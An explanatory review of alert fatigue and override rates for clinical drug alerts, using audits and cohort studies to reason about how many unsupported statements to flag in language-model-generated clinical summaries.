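# Alert fatigue in clinical decision support and how many statements to flag in generated clinical summaries

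## Clinical alerts, overrides and flagged summary statements

Clinical decision support is software, usually part of the electronic health record, that compares a patient's record with stored medical rules and offers advice while a clinician works. Much of this advice comes as alerts, which are messages about a patient or an order, for example that two drugs interact or that the patient is allergic to one of them. Alerts about recommended care, such as a vaccine or a screening test, are called reminders. Clinicians do not follow most alerts, and the usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts, including useful ones, because there are too many or too many are irrelevant.

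Language models can now draft summaries of a patient's chart, but they sometimes write sentences that the chart does not support. Software can flag the doubtful sentences so that readers know which ones to check, and whoever designs the display has to decide how many to flag. Drug alerts are the obvious precedent because clinicians have worked with them for years.

### From order to override

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes how software checked for drug interactions in 36 practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a primary care physician prescribed a new drug, such as amlodipine for blood pressure to a patient already taking simvastatin for cholesterol, the software checked the order against the patient's active medications using about 5,000 interaction rules. A match produced an alert at one of three levels. Level 1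 alerts covered life-threatening combinations, and the prescriber could not proceed without discontinuing the interacting drug. Level 2 alerts covered combinations likely to cause serious injury, and the prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert. Level 3 alerts covered less serious interactions and appeared on the screen without stopping the order.

Level 1 and 2 alerts are interruptive, and Level 3 alerts are non-interruptive. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) defines interruptive alerts as pop-ups that require the user to act or acknowledge.

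Amlodipine with simvastatin was the most common Level 2 pair in the sample of overrides that Slight and colleagues examined. The pop-up showed the interaction, a recommended course of action and a link to a reference text on the drugs. A physician who wanted to go ahead had to pick a reason from a short list, which included "Will monitor as recommended", "Patient has already tolerated combination" and "Other". The physician could order a follow-up laboratory test at the same time. The prescription then went through, and the database recorded both drugs, the date, the practice, the prescriber and the stated reason.

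A prescriber overrides an alert by proceeding without doing what it advised. If the prescriber responds to the alert by promising to monitor the patient, the entry records that intention but does not show whether the monitoring happened. Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 overrides that they had judged clinically acceptable and in which the prescriber had made this promise. They looked for the relevant test within a set period, such as 12 weeks for creatine kinase, a blood marker of muscle damage, and found it in 43 cases (35.5 percent). The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the figure probably does not describe the average physician.

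An override is appropriate if reviewers applying stated criteria judge it clinically correct. The panel in this study counted every override of an alert about prescribing sildenafil with nitroglycerin as inappropriate, because together the drugs can sharply lower blood pressure. It accepted overrides for interacting drugs that the patient would only apply to the skin, eyes or ears.

Studies also define acceptance, the opposite of an override, differently. Slight and colleagues counted an alert as accepted if the prescriber did not override it, which was the case for 40 percent of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or merely opened the set of orders that the reminder highlighted.

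### From flag to chart

In a summary, the equivalent of the dangerous order is a sentence that the chart does not support. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) includes an example from a doctor's discharge summary for a patient who had come in with double vision. The summary advised the patient to "continue your home dose of metoprolol and simvastatin". Medical experts compared the summary with its source, a clinical note called the hospital course, and marked medication advice in the summary as unsupported. Experts have annotated the same kind of error in machine-written summaries, so we can suppose that a language model wrote this sentence.

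In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that could flag the simvastatin sentence. A second language model, the judge, compares each summary sentence with the source and rates it supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The judge rates each sentence five times because its answers vary, and the average is the sentence's support score. The system marks a sentence in red if its score is at or below a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold flags more sentences. If the judge rated the simvastatin sentence "partly supported" twice and "unsupported" three times, its score would be 0.2. The system would then flag it at a threshold of 0.70, the value used in one example that the paper prints in full.

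Xiao and colleagues score uncertainty at a finer level, for each token (a word or part of a word). They run an existing summary through a language model with and without the hospital course, then train a classifier on the differences to produce the scores. Applying a threshold to these scores could flag only the word "simvastatin".

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a summarizer that tags each new statement with the note it came from and later turns the tag into a citation. A reader can then check a flagged statement, such as one saying that the patient takes simvastatin at home, against the cited note. If the note lists simvastatin among the patient's home drugs, the statement stays and the flag was a false alarm. If the note records that a physician stopped the drug, the reader corrects the statement. Checking takes longer if the note does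 not mention simvastatin, because the reader then has to search the rest of the chart, perhaps starting with the admission medication list, before concluding that nothing supports the statement.

An unsupported statement can still be true. The patient with double vision may well have been taking simvastatin at home, but the experts judged only whether the hospital course supported the advice. Most tests of flags count a statement as an error if the source doesn't support it, because researchers can check that without knowing the patient.

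A flag also cannot mark what a summary leaves out. Bedi and colleagues handle omissions separately, by highlighting source sentences that appear to be important and missing from the draft.

### Base rate, precision, recall and flag density

Bedi and colleagues give an example from a clinic visit by a 58-year-old man with heart failure. The generated summary has 33 sentences, two of which are unsupported according to reference labels from a larger language model. One says that a nurse will review the patient's medications and explain how to take them, but the doctor had said only that the nurse would come in and see him. The system flags six sentences, including both unsupported ones.

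| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Supported | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| Total | 6 | 27 | 33 |

The base rate is the share of all statements that are wrong, here 2 of 33, or about 6 percent. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real errors that are flagged, here 2 of 2. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that mark real errors, here 2 of 6, or 33 percent. Flag density is the share of statements that are flagged, here 6 of 33, or 18 percent, though some researchers report it as the number of flags per summary. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct statements that are flagged, here 4 of 31, or about 13 percent.

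The last of these terms has more than one meaning in the literature on alerts. Dividing the four mistaken flags by the 31 sound sentences gives 13 percent, while dividing them by all six flags gives 67 percent.

Precision follows from the other quantities:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all sentences that are wrong and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are sound and flagged, so it equals the flag density. For the clinic visit, the formula gives (2/33) / (2/33 + 4/33) = 1/3, which matches the direct count.

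Precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors. If the same detector, with full recall and a false-alarm rate of 4 in 31, were applied to summaries in which one sentence in 100 is wrong, its precision would fall to about 7 percent, or roughly 13 false flags for each correct one. If one sentence in five were wrong, its precision would be about 66 percent.

All of these figures depend on the labels. In the clinic example, a sentence about monitoring blood pressure and reporting changes to the physician is labeled unsupported, while one about monitoring the patient's condition and reporting concerns to the physician is labeled supported. The judge gave both the same low score of 0.10. If the second sentence were labeled unsupported, precision would rise from two in six to three in six with the same flags.

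The same definitions apply to drug alerts, with orders in place of sentences. The base rate is the share of orders that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert. An alert log can help reviewers estimate precision, since they can judge each alert that fired, but estimating recall also requires data on dangerous orders that triggered no alert, which the log does not record.

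Researchers separately measure two ways that readers respond to a warning system. Compliance is acting when a warning appears, and reliance is assuming that all is well when none does. In the clinic example, a compliant reader checks the six flagged sentences, and a reliant reader skips the other 27. Skipping them does no harm here because the system flagged both errors, but with lower recall, a reliant reader would miss the errors it left unflagged.

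### What would count as alert fatigue

An override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians override. It cannot show whether they have alert fatigue, which would mean that they would have responded better to an alert if they had seen fewer alerts, or fewer irrelevant ones. A physician who overrides 90 out of 100 alerts because those 90 do not apply to the patients, and who acts on the other ten, has an override rate of 90 percent and no fatigue. A colleague who has stopped reading the alerts can have the same rate, with several warnings about dangerous orders among the 90 overridden.

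Many writers treat alert fatigue and high override rates as interchangeable. In 2017, Ancker and colleagues cited override rates of 49 to 96 percent and observed that people blamed alert fatigue for such rates, although the concept was poorly defined. In their 2025 systematic review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed still found no consistent measure of alert fatigue.

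The fullest search for a definition of alert fatigue is a 2026 paper by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*. They planned to review systematic reviews, which they assumed would contain standard criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue was present. They found so few that they widened the search to any review reporting a figure about alerts or responses. Of the 22 reviews they included, one, by Kane-Gill and colleagues in 2017, gave an operational definition. It used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue.

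Using the number of alerts as a proxy for alert fatigue measures the suspected cause instead of the effect. By that measure, a hospital that halves its alerts has halved its fatigue, regardless of how its clinicians respond. Kane-Gill and colleagues themselves suggested a better measure for future work, the rate of inappropriate overrides accompanied by signs of high mental load or desensitization. But only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate, while 12 reported alert quantity and ten reported override rates. Better definitions may exist in individual primary studies, which a review of reviews can miss, but they have not become standard.

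Ray and colleagues also describe a pattern that might distinguish fatigue from judgment. If clinicians have stopped attending to alerts in general, they should override every type at a similarly high rate, and the most relevant type should have the most inappropriate overrides. Rates that differ sharply between types suggest that clinicians are still choosing which alerts to override, perhaps badly. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. They suggest that prescribers may have underrated these alerts, in which case making the severity clearer might help more than showing fewer alerts. The test is suggestive at best, since tired clinicians could still give some types more attention than others.

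The two main explanations for alert fatigue are overload and desensitization, which Ancker and colleagues distinguish. Overload means clinicians have too little time or attention to sort useful alerts from useless ones. Desensitization means clinicians respond less to an alert after repeated exposure to it.

Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences on how clinicians engage with alerts. An investigator would first need explicit criteria for a correct response to each alert, then a period of observation to set the baseline, then a follow-up long enough to tell a lasting decline from one caused by a busy season. Nobody has yet validated the measure, and Ray and colleagues call their propositions hypothetical.

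Defining alert fatigue as a sustained decline in response to alerts seems to suit desensitization better than overload. A physician who misses useful alerts on crowded days but catches them on quiet ones may show no sustained decline. The definition also leaves out a physician who ignored alerts from the first week, because there was no earlier period of better response. Ray and colleagues assume, for now, that alerts do harm only after accumulating over time.

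### Pop-ups and flagged sentences

Evidence about alerts comes mostly from reminders and messages attached to orders. Clinicians see flagged sentences under different conditions, including the time involved. Khan and Schnipper cite a large health system where interruptive inpatient alerts fired 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is just under five seconds per alert, which is enough time to dismiss a pop-up but hardly enough to investigate it.

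Checking the patient's record takes longer. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, a study of non-interruptive alerts in primary care, physicians went straight from the alert to the patient's record in 208 of 616 cases. They spent a mean of 106 seconds on that patient in the five minutes after opening an alert. For flagged sentences, the only available figure is the time for the whole document. Three clinicians who reviewed and edited summaries for Bedi and colleagues took about 11 minutes per document, with or without flags, and the researchers did not log whether the clinicians accepted or rejected each flag.

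| | Pop-up drug alert | Flagged summary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it interrupt? | Yes. The order waits until the clinician responds. | Usually not. The reader can pass over the mark. |
| Is dismissal logged? | Usually, often with a coded reason. | Not necessarily. Bedi and colleagues kept no log of responses to single flags. |
| What does checking cost? | Seconds to dismiss; longer if the clinician opens the record. | A search of the source notes, shorter if the sentence links to one. |
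| Whose possible error is it? | The clinician's, in the order just entered. | The software's, in a sentence it generated. |

Hospitals could change what the first two rows describe. Prescribers are already free to ignore Level 3 drug alerts, and one clinician whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted more alerts to work that way, as flags that stay in view without interrupting work. Conversely, a record system could prevent physicians from signing a summary until they had responded to every flag. Each flag would then be an interruptive alert, and the system would have a log of dismissals.

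## Audits of alert logs and of the reasons for overrides

### How often prescribers override alerts

An audit of an alert log counts the alerts that fired and records how prescribers responded to each one. O'Sullivan and colleagues collected 44 such studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in the individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. They posted the review in November 2025, before it had been peer reviewed.

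The confidence interval describes how precisely the studies estimate the average, and a particular hospital's rate can easily fall outside it. The average also depends on which studies are included. In a 2024 meta-analysis, the average was 90 percent (85 to 95), and almost all the variation among the studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance.

Override rates have long been high. van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and reported rates of 49 to 96 percent. A later review of 34 studies, limited to interaction alerts, found rates of 55 to 98 percent. The reviews probably share some studies, which may partly explain why their ranges are similar. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes two academic medical centers where the override rate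 for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013.

Studies also differ in what they count as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert then ordered the same drug again. The study therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, which the group's earlier work had not done. Logs can also record an override when the alert did change the treatment, for example when a physician clicks past the alert and stops the interacting drug an hour later.

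### The reasons prescribers give

Many systems prompt prescribers for an override reason before the order goes through. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts in one year at a hospital in Medina. Physicians overrode 92.2 percent of them, and the most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33 percent) and that they would adjust the dose (27.1 percent). *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers 4.4 million alerts in Saudi Arabia, found an override rate of 95 percent and no recorded reason in 37.7 percent of cases.

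Slight and colleagues compared the stated reasons with the patients' charts. Physicians who promised to monitor the patient often did not, as described in the previous section. Those who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. The charts supported statements about the past more often. When physicians wrote that the patient already tolerated the combination, enough time had passed to support the claim in 63 of 78 cases. The reviewers also found a plausible reason in the notes for 70 of 80 overrides marked "other" without explanation.

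Some override reasons are complaints about the software. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 audits, lists complaints from prescribers that the medication list was out of date, the alert was clinically irrelevant or the system had misread the prescription. These entries can help a hospital repair its alerts. They are less useful for measuring attention, because physicians can pick "will monitor" from the menu whether or not they have read the alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues likewise concluded that the most common reasons offered limited insight into alert fatigue.

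### How reviewers decide that an override was a mistake

A panel of physicians, pharmacists and sometimes nurses writes criteria for judging whether overrides of each type of alert were appropriate, drawing on guidelines and earlier studies. Reviewers then apply the criteria to a sample of overrides, using the patients' charts, and settle disagreements by discussion. Poly and colleagues report very good agreement between reviewers, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. High agreement means that the reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, though a different panel could have written different criteria.

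Two audits of what is almost certainly the same log show how much this matters. Slight and colleagues examined 24,849 interaction alerts from outpatient practices between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers overrode 60.2 percent of them, and the panel judged 68.2 percent of the sampled overrides appropriate. Another outpatient audit, from the same years and with several of the same researchers, had about 24,900 interaction alerts and the same override rate, but a table compiled by Poly and colleagues lists only 12 percent of its interaction overrides as appropriate. Slight and colleagues chose the prescribers with the highest override rates, which should have made their share of appropriate overrides the lower of the two.

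The 12 percent could be a copying error. The review contains at least one such error. It gives the override rate in the study by Slight and colleagues as 53.4 percent, but that figure is the share of sampled overrides that came from the ten most common pairs of drug classes. However, the criteria alone can change the result a lot. The panel in that study classified most overrides by drug pair, so an override could pass even if the physician never did the promised monitoring. If the physician also had to carry out the intended action, only 214 of the 496 overrides (43 percent) would pass.

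A single drug pair can also change the measured rate of inappropriate overrides. The panel judged every override involving sildenafil and tamsulosin, a drug for prostate symptoms, inappropriate because together they can lower blood pressure. That pair accounted for 25 of the 158 inappropriate overrides. If the panel had accepted those 25, the rate would have been 27 percent instead of 32.

In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. The low figure matches a Belgian audit, discussed below, that counted an override as a mistake only if a pharmacist who reviewed it later found that something still needed to be done. At the other extreme, Poly and colleagues list an intensive-care audit that found none of its interaction overrides appropriate. That audit sampled overrides in which the prescriber had called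 the warning inaccurate, and these differ greatly from overrides in general. The range is this wide mostly because the studies used different questions and samples, so it should not be read as a range of clinical competence.

### Two alert systems in one hospital's intensive care units

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its home-grown record system with a commercial one in 2015. The new system did not keep the changes the hospital had spent years making to tailor its alerts. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found much higher rates of alerts and overrides in the commercial system.

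The group also judged whether overrides were appropriate under each system. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2017) covered the old system, and a later audit in six units covered the new one. The table gives the percentages that Poly and colleagues report.

| Alert type | Old system: alerts overridden | Old system: overrides judged appropriate | New system: alerts overridden | New system: overrides judged appropriate |
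|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46.3 | 94.0 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Drug interaction | 56.3 | 84.0 | 91.9 | 82.0 |
| Kidney function | 74.4 | 27.0 | 97.1 | 87.5 |
| Older patients | 87.1 | 57.0 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| Dose | – | – | 96.8 | 43.9 |

For kidney alerts, the override rate rose by 23 percentage points, while the share of overrides that were appropriate more than tripled. The commercial system warned about routine electrolyte orders, such as potassium chloride. The auditors considered these warnings clinically insignificant, and they made up half of the kidney overrides in the later sample. Judged by the override rate alone, clinicians would have seemed to have become more careless.

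Alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients showed the opposite pattern. Clinicians using the new system overrode very few of them, but reviewers judged six in seven of those overrides to be mistakes. Because overrides were so rare, this amounts to about two mistaken overrides per 100 alerts. The sample included only 21 overrides of these alerts, and the two audits did not select exactly the same alerts.

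In *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) studied intensive-care dose alerts in overlapping months. According to Poly and colleagues, Wong's team judged 88.8 percent of overrides appropriate, twice the share in the table. Selection probably also explains this difference.

### Harm after an override

Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. The later Boston audit is among the most detailed to do so for any kind of drug alert. One reviewer summarized the relevant chart data for each patient who had received the drug. Two others then used the summary to judge how likely it was that the patient had suffered the kind of adverse drug event (an injury from a drug) that the alert concerned. They did not know whether the override had been classed as appropriate.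 Poly and colleagues report that the audit found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

This is the best reason to think that reviewers' judgments reflect real risk, but some of the sixfold difference may come from how the audit used the QTc interval, a measurement on the electrocardiogram (ECG). The audit found 56 adverse events, and reviewers considered 52 of them only possibly due to the drug. Of the 50 that they rated serious, 36 were prolongation of the QTc interval, which signals a risk of dangerous heart rhythms. The audit counted a QTc above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event even if the patient felt nothing. It also used the patient's QTc before treatment to judge whether an override was appropriate. A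 patient who started with a long QTc was therefore more likely both to have the override judged inappropriate and to exceed 500 milliseconds afterwards.

The other Boston studies found fewer events. For dose alerts, Poly and colleagues cite 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. Wong, Amato and colleagues found seven events under the old system, and these were again more likely after inappropriate overrides. Wong, Wright and colleagues found none after 43 overrides of alerts about contraindicated drug pairs, but with so small a sample the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

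These comparisons cover only overrides, so they do not show how patients would have fared if the prescriber had followed the alert, which might have meant a weaker drug or delayed treatment. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of literature through the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patient outcomes as unproven.

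### Very severe interaction alerts in Leuven

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) covers a step that most audits leave out, the pharmacist's review of overrides. At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, prescribers must type a reason and confirm it with a password to override a very severe interaction alert. Over two years the system produced 38,409 such alerts, fewer than one for every 100 prescriptions. Prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them, even though the alerts were rare and took effort to override.

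The overrides were due in large part to the software's rules. The software compared each new drug with everything prescribed within seven days before or after it, even if the patient would not take the two together. Half of the alerts concerned two anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clotting), usually because a physician was switching a patient from one to the other. The typical reason for overriding these alerts was "no concurrent therapy". Nearly a third of the alerts concerned two drugs that prolong the QTc interval, and for these the software did not use the patient's ECG.

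Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides and sent the physician a recommendation in 453 cases, the 3.2 percent mentioned above. Physicians accepted 79.2 percent of the recommendations. Anticoagulant alerts lowered the overall intervention rate, which was 5.9 percent without them. Pharmacists intervened in 10 of the 63 cases involving the epilepsy drug valproic acid combined with carbapenem antibiotics.

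The absence of a pharmacist's recommendation is a lenient test of whether an override was appropriate. Van De Sijpe and colleagues point out that the alert may have prompted the physician to stop a drug or order an ECG before the pharmacist looked. The pharmacists also worked quickly, handling about 23 of these overrides per working day in a half-time post that included other checks. They let 97 percent of the overrides pass, so their own attention could have lapsed too.

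In 88 of the 8,159 anticoagulant overrides that the pharmacists reviewed, the patient was due to receive both drugs, which carried a high risk of major bleeding. The prescribers had given the same reason as in the harmless cases, "no concurrent therapy". Van De Sijpe and colleagues regard this as a strong sign of alert fatigue. The mistake is consistent with fatigue, but a physician who read the alert carefully could also make it if they believed that the first drug had already been stopped.

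Weighing the 88 cases also requires knowing how many real double prescriptions the alert prevented, which can't be determined from the published figures. Prescribers accepted about 1,500 anticoagulant alerts and, if the reviewed overrides are typical, missed about 190 real cases in all. They caught 89 percent of the dangerous orders if every accepted alert concerned a real case, but 44 percent if only one in ten did.

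The hospital also surveyed its physicians. Of the 173 whose answers counted, 88.4 percent rated the system moderately to very useful, and nearly half said an alert had led them to change a prescription in the past three months. When asked why they overrode alerts, 37.6 percent chose clinical irrelevance and 35.3 percent said the interaction was no longer present. Of those who answered the question about specific alerts, 36.4 percent named the anticoagulant alert among the least useful and 31.2 percent named it among the most useful. Only about one physician in ten responded to the survey, and those with an interest in the system may have been more likely to respond. Still, the respondents do not seem to have stopped reading alerts altogether.

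### Alerts closed within three seconds

Viewing times seem to measure attention more directly. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed 1.2 million pop-ups over 17 months at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Clinicians closed 67 percent of inpatient alerts and 39 percent of outpatient alerts in under three seconds, or about 60 percent overall. The study left out drug-interaction alerts because the system could not time them accurately, so these figures do not describe the overrides discussed so far.

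Three seconds is too short to open a chart and check a laboratory result, so a clinician who closes an alert that fast has decided from its wording, from what they already knew or from habit. The time alone does not show which. Someone who has seen the same message 50 times can recognize it at a glance and may be right to dismiss it. The Duke researchers accept this possibility but suspect that many closures in under two seconds were habitual.

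Viewing time also depends on the response an alert requires. Inpatient alerts that needed one click stayed open for a median of just over two seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for those that required typing or a choice from a menu. Patient-safety alerts stayed open for 5.2 seconds, twice as long as the others. Clinicians could have been more concerned about these alerts, but the difference may also reflect that they were rarer and more often required a typed reply or a changed order.

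*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* found that clinicians kept a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure open for a median of ten seconds in the first two months and six seconds from the third month on. Either they had learned its contents or they had begun to skip the text. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required checking whether their treatment of high blood pressure got worse as viewing time fell, but the study had no data on changes in care.

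The alerts were spread very unevenly across clinicians. The median clinician saw 12 of these pop-ups a month and spent less than a minute on them. The busiest 5 percent saw 41 percent of all alerts, an average of 169 a month each. If volume wears clinicians down, a staff-wide average could easily hide the effect.

### Tired clinicians or poor alerts

Pharmaceutical Press, a publisher of drug information, describes an emergency department in which only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically appropriate. A physician who judged every alert correctly would have overridden the other 354, or 92.7 percent of the total. A physician who accepted 28 alerts at random would have had the same override rate but caught only about two of the appropriate ones. The department's actual override rate was over 90 percent, and reviewers judged most of the responses appropriate, so its physicians' decisions were closer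 to correct judgment than to random acceptance.

Audits that go beyond the override rate contain evidence for both explanations. In the Boston units, clinicians overrode more than 80 percent of most alert types but accepted nearly all the warnings about older patients. Such a large difference suggests that they were still choosing which alerts to override. By contrast, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reports that a small number of prescribers accounted for a large share of the overrides. For alerts about the diabetes drug metformin, overrides by physicians who rarely overrode were appropriate more often than overrides by those who did so frequently. Indiscriminate dismissal would produce that pattern, although frequent overriders may have known less about the drug or treated different patients.

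Neither finding establishes alert fatigue, because neither shows that the alerts caused the behavior. Most audits pool the overrides from a period, so they can't show whether a physician gradually stopped reading alerts or never read them.

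## Cohort studies of alert volume and response

To test whether frequent alerts make clinicians less responsive, researchers have to link each clinician's responses to the number of alerts they received. Only a few cohort studies have done this. The two most detailed found that clinicians responded less to reminders when they received more of them. A study of drug alerts found no such relation, and neither did a comparison across published audits.

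In this kind of data, overload should appear as a weaker response to alerts during crowded visits or under a heavy workload, while desensitization should appear as clinicians responding well to a new alert at first and then less over time.

### Reminders in the same visit

Ancker and colleagues followed 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of community health centers in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. Their data included 1.27 million reminders, which usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record, and 326,000 drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19.4 percent of them.

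The acceptance rate fell by a relative 30 percent for each additional reminder per visit (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 40). If clinicians with three reminders per visit accept 20 percent of them, the model predicts 14 percent for clinicians with four. In the unadjusted data, clinicians above the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8 percent of reminders, and those below it accepted 26.7 percent.

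Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, meaning reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of the median clinician's reminders were repeats. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10 percent drop in acceptance. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand.

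Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year accepted reminders at about the same rate as those with fewer. However, annual totals are a crude measure of workload, since a physician who works two busy days a week can have the same total as one who works five quiet days. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so clinicians may still have missed more alerts on busy days.

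More recent data from NYU Langone Health, also in New York, show the same pattern but are much weaker evidence. In *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied an advisory that suggested changing or reducing diabetes drugs for patients aged 75 or older. Each additional advisory in the same visit roughly halved the odds that the clinician acted (odds ratio 0.47, 95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.60). Odds are the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting. The advisory fired 66,634 times between 2016 and 2023, but clinicians acted through it only 67 times, so a few visits could shift the estimate. The abstract also gives the odds ratio for acting as 0.68, but the results section reports that figure for leaving a comment.

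### Drug alerts at the New York clinics

Clinicians accepted only 0.3 percent of the drug alerts that Ancker and colleagues studied, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall, even if clinicians were fatigued (a floor effect). The estimated effect of one more drug alert per visit on acceptance ranged from a drop of more than half to a fourfold rise, which is too wide a range to support any conclusion.

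Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent of drug alerts and physicians 0.2 percent, and the gap remained after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and so may rely more on the software's advice. If so, many of the physicians' overrides may reflect confidence in their own knowledge.

Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, with acceptance nearly doubling for each additional drug alert (ratio 1.91, 95 percent confidence interval 1.39 to 2.64). Likewise, those who received more reminders per visit accepted more drug alerts (ratio 1.49). These results also fit poorly with the overload explanation, because if alerts of every kind compete for the same attention, more drug alerts should reduce the response to reminders.

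Ancker and colleagues did not expect the first of these results. They suggest that patients who take many drugs might explain it, since these patients trigger more drug alerts and may also need more of the care that reminders recommend. Before adjustment, the association was much weaker (ratio 1.17) and could have been due to chance, so it depends on which other variables are in the model. These data do not support the idea that the total number of alerts in a visit determines how clinicians respond.

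### Reminders over the previous 90 days

Clinicians might also respond less because of alerts they saw in earlier weeks. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, using a single non-interruptive alert at UCLA Health, a large academic health system in Los Angeles. The alert appeared when a patient's answers to a screening questionnaire suggested at least mild depression.

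The study counted it as a response if the physician added a diagnosis, opened a link to clinical guidance or clicked a button, for example to record that treatment had started or that the patient had refused it. The study covered 55,649 office visits with 418 physicians between September 2017 and February 2021. For each visit, the researchers counted all the reminders except drug alerts that the physician had seen in the previous 90 days, then used this count to divide the visits into four groups of nearly equal size.

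| Reminders seen in previous 90 days | Adjusted odds of response | Adjusted chance of response | Odds with three or more other reminders in the visit, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 125 | 1 (reference) | 39.3% | No significant difference |
| 125–333 | 1.12 | 42.0% | 0.70 |
| 334–720 | 0.71 | 31.5% | 0.56 |
| Over 720 | 0.38 | 19.8% | No significant difference |

Physicians who had seen the most reminders were about half as likely to respond as those who had seen the fewest. The odds ratio of 0.38 makes the gap look larger because odds change faster than probabilities in this range.

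Other reminders in the same visit had a smaller effect. Across all visits, the adjusted chance of a response was 35.2 percent with no other reminder, 30.8 percent with one and 29.7 percent with three or more, so most of the drop came with the first. The effect was significant only in the two middle groups (last column of the table). Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians with little recent exposure could handle several reminders in one visit, while the response rate of those with the most exposure was already as low as it would go. But that group's rate was about 20 percent, so it could still have fallen, unlike the acceptance rate for drug alerts in New York.

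The timing also suggests that the effect of exposure to reminders builds up over time. Until January 2019, physicians responded in 50 to 60 percent of visits each month. In June 2019 the average number of other reminders in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and responses then declined gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the Covid-19 shutdown in March 2020, so neither event can have started it.

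Responses fell as the 90-day count rose, rather than as soon as the extra reminders appeared, which suggests that crowding within visits was not the whole cause. Desensitization to the depression alert alone doesn't fit well either, because physicians had responded at a steady rate for more than a year. However, the 90-day count would have fully reflected a single doubling in June by September, so any later decline would need another cause, such as still more reminders or a loss of interest in depression screening.

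Murad and colleagues also reran the analysis comparing each physician's visits only with that physician's other visits, and the results did not change significantly. This makes it unlikely that the main finding just reflects a group of unresponsive physicians who happen to receive many alerts. But this comparison depends largely on changes over time, and the researchers do not list calendar date among the variables they adjusted for. They also do not list the number of visits, so a high 90-day count could partly mean that the physician was busy.

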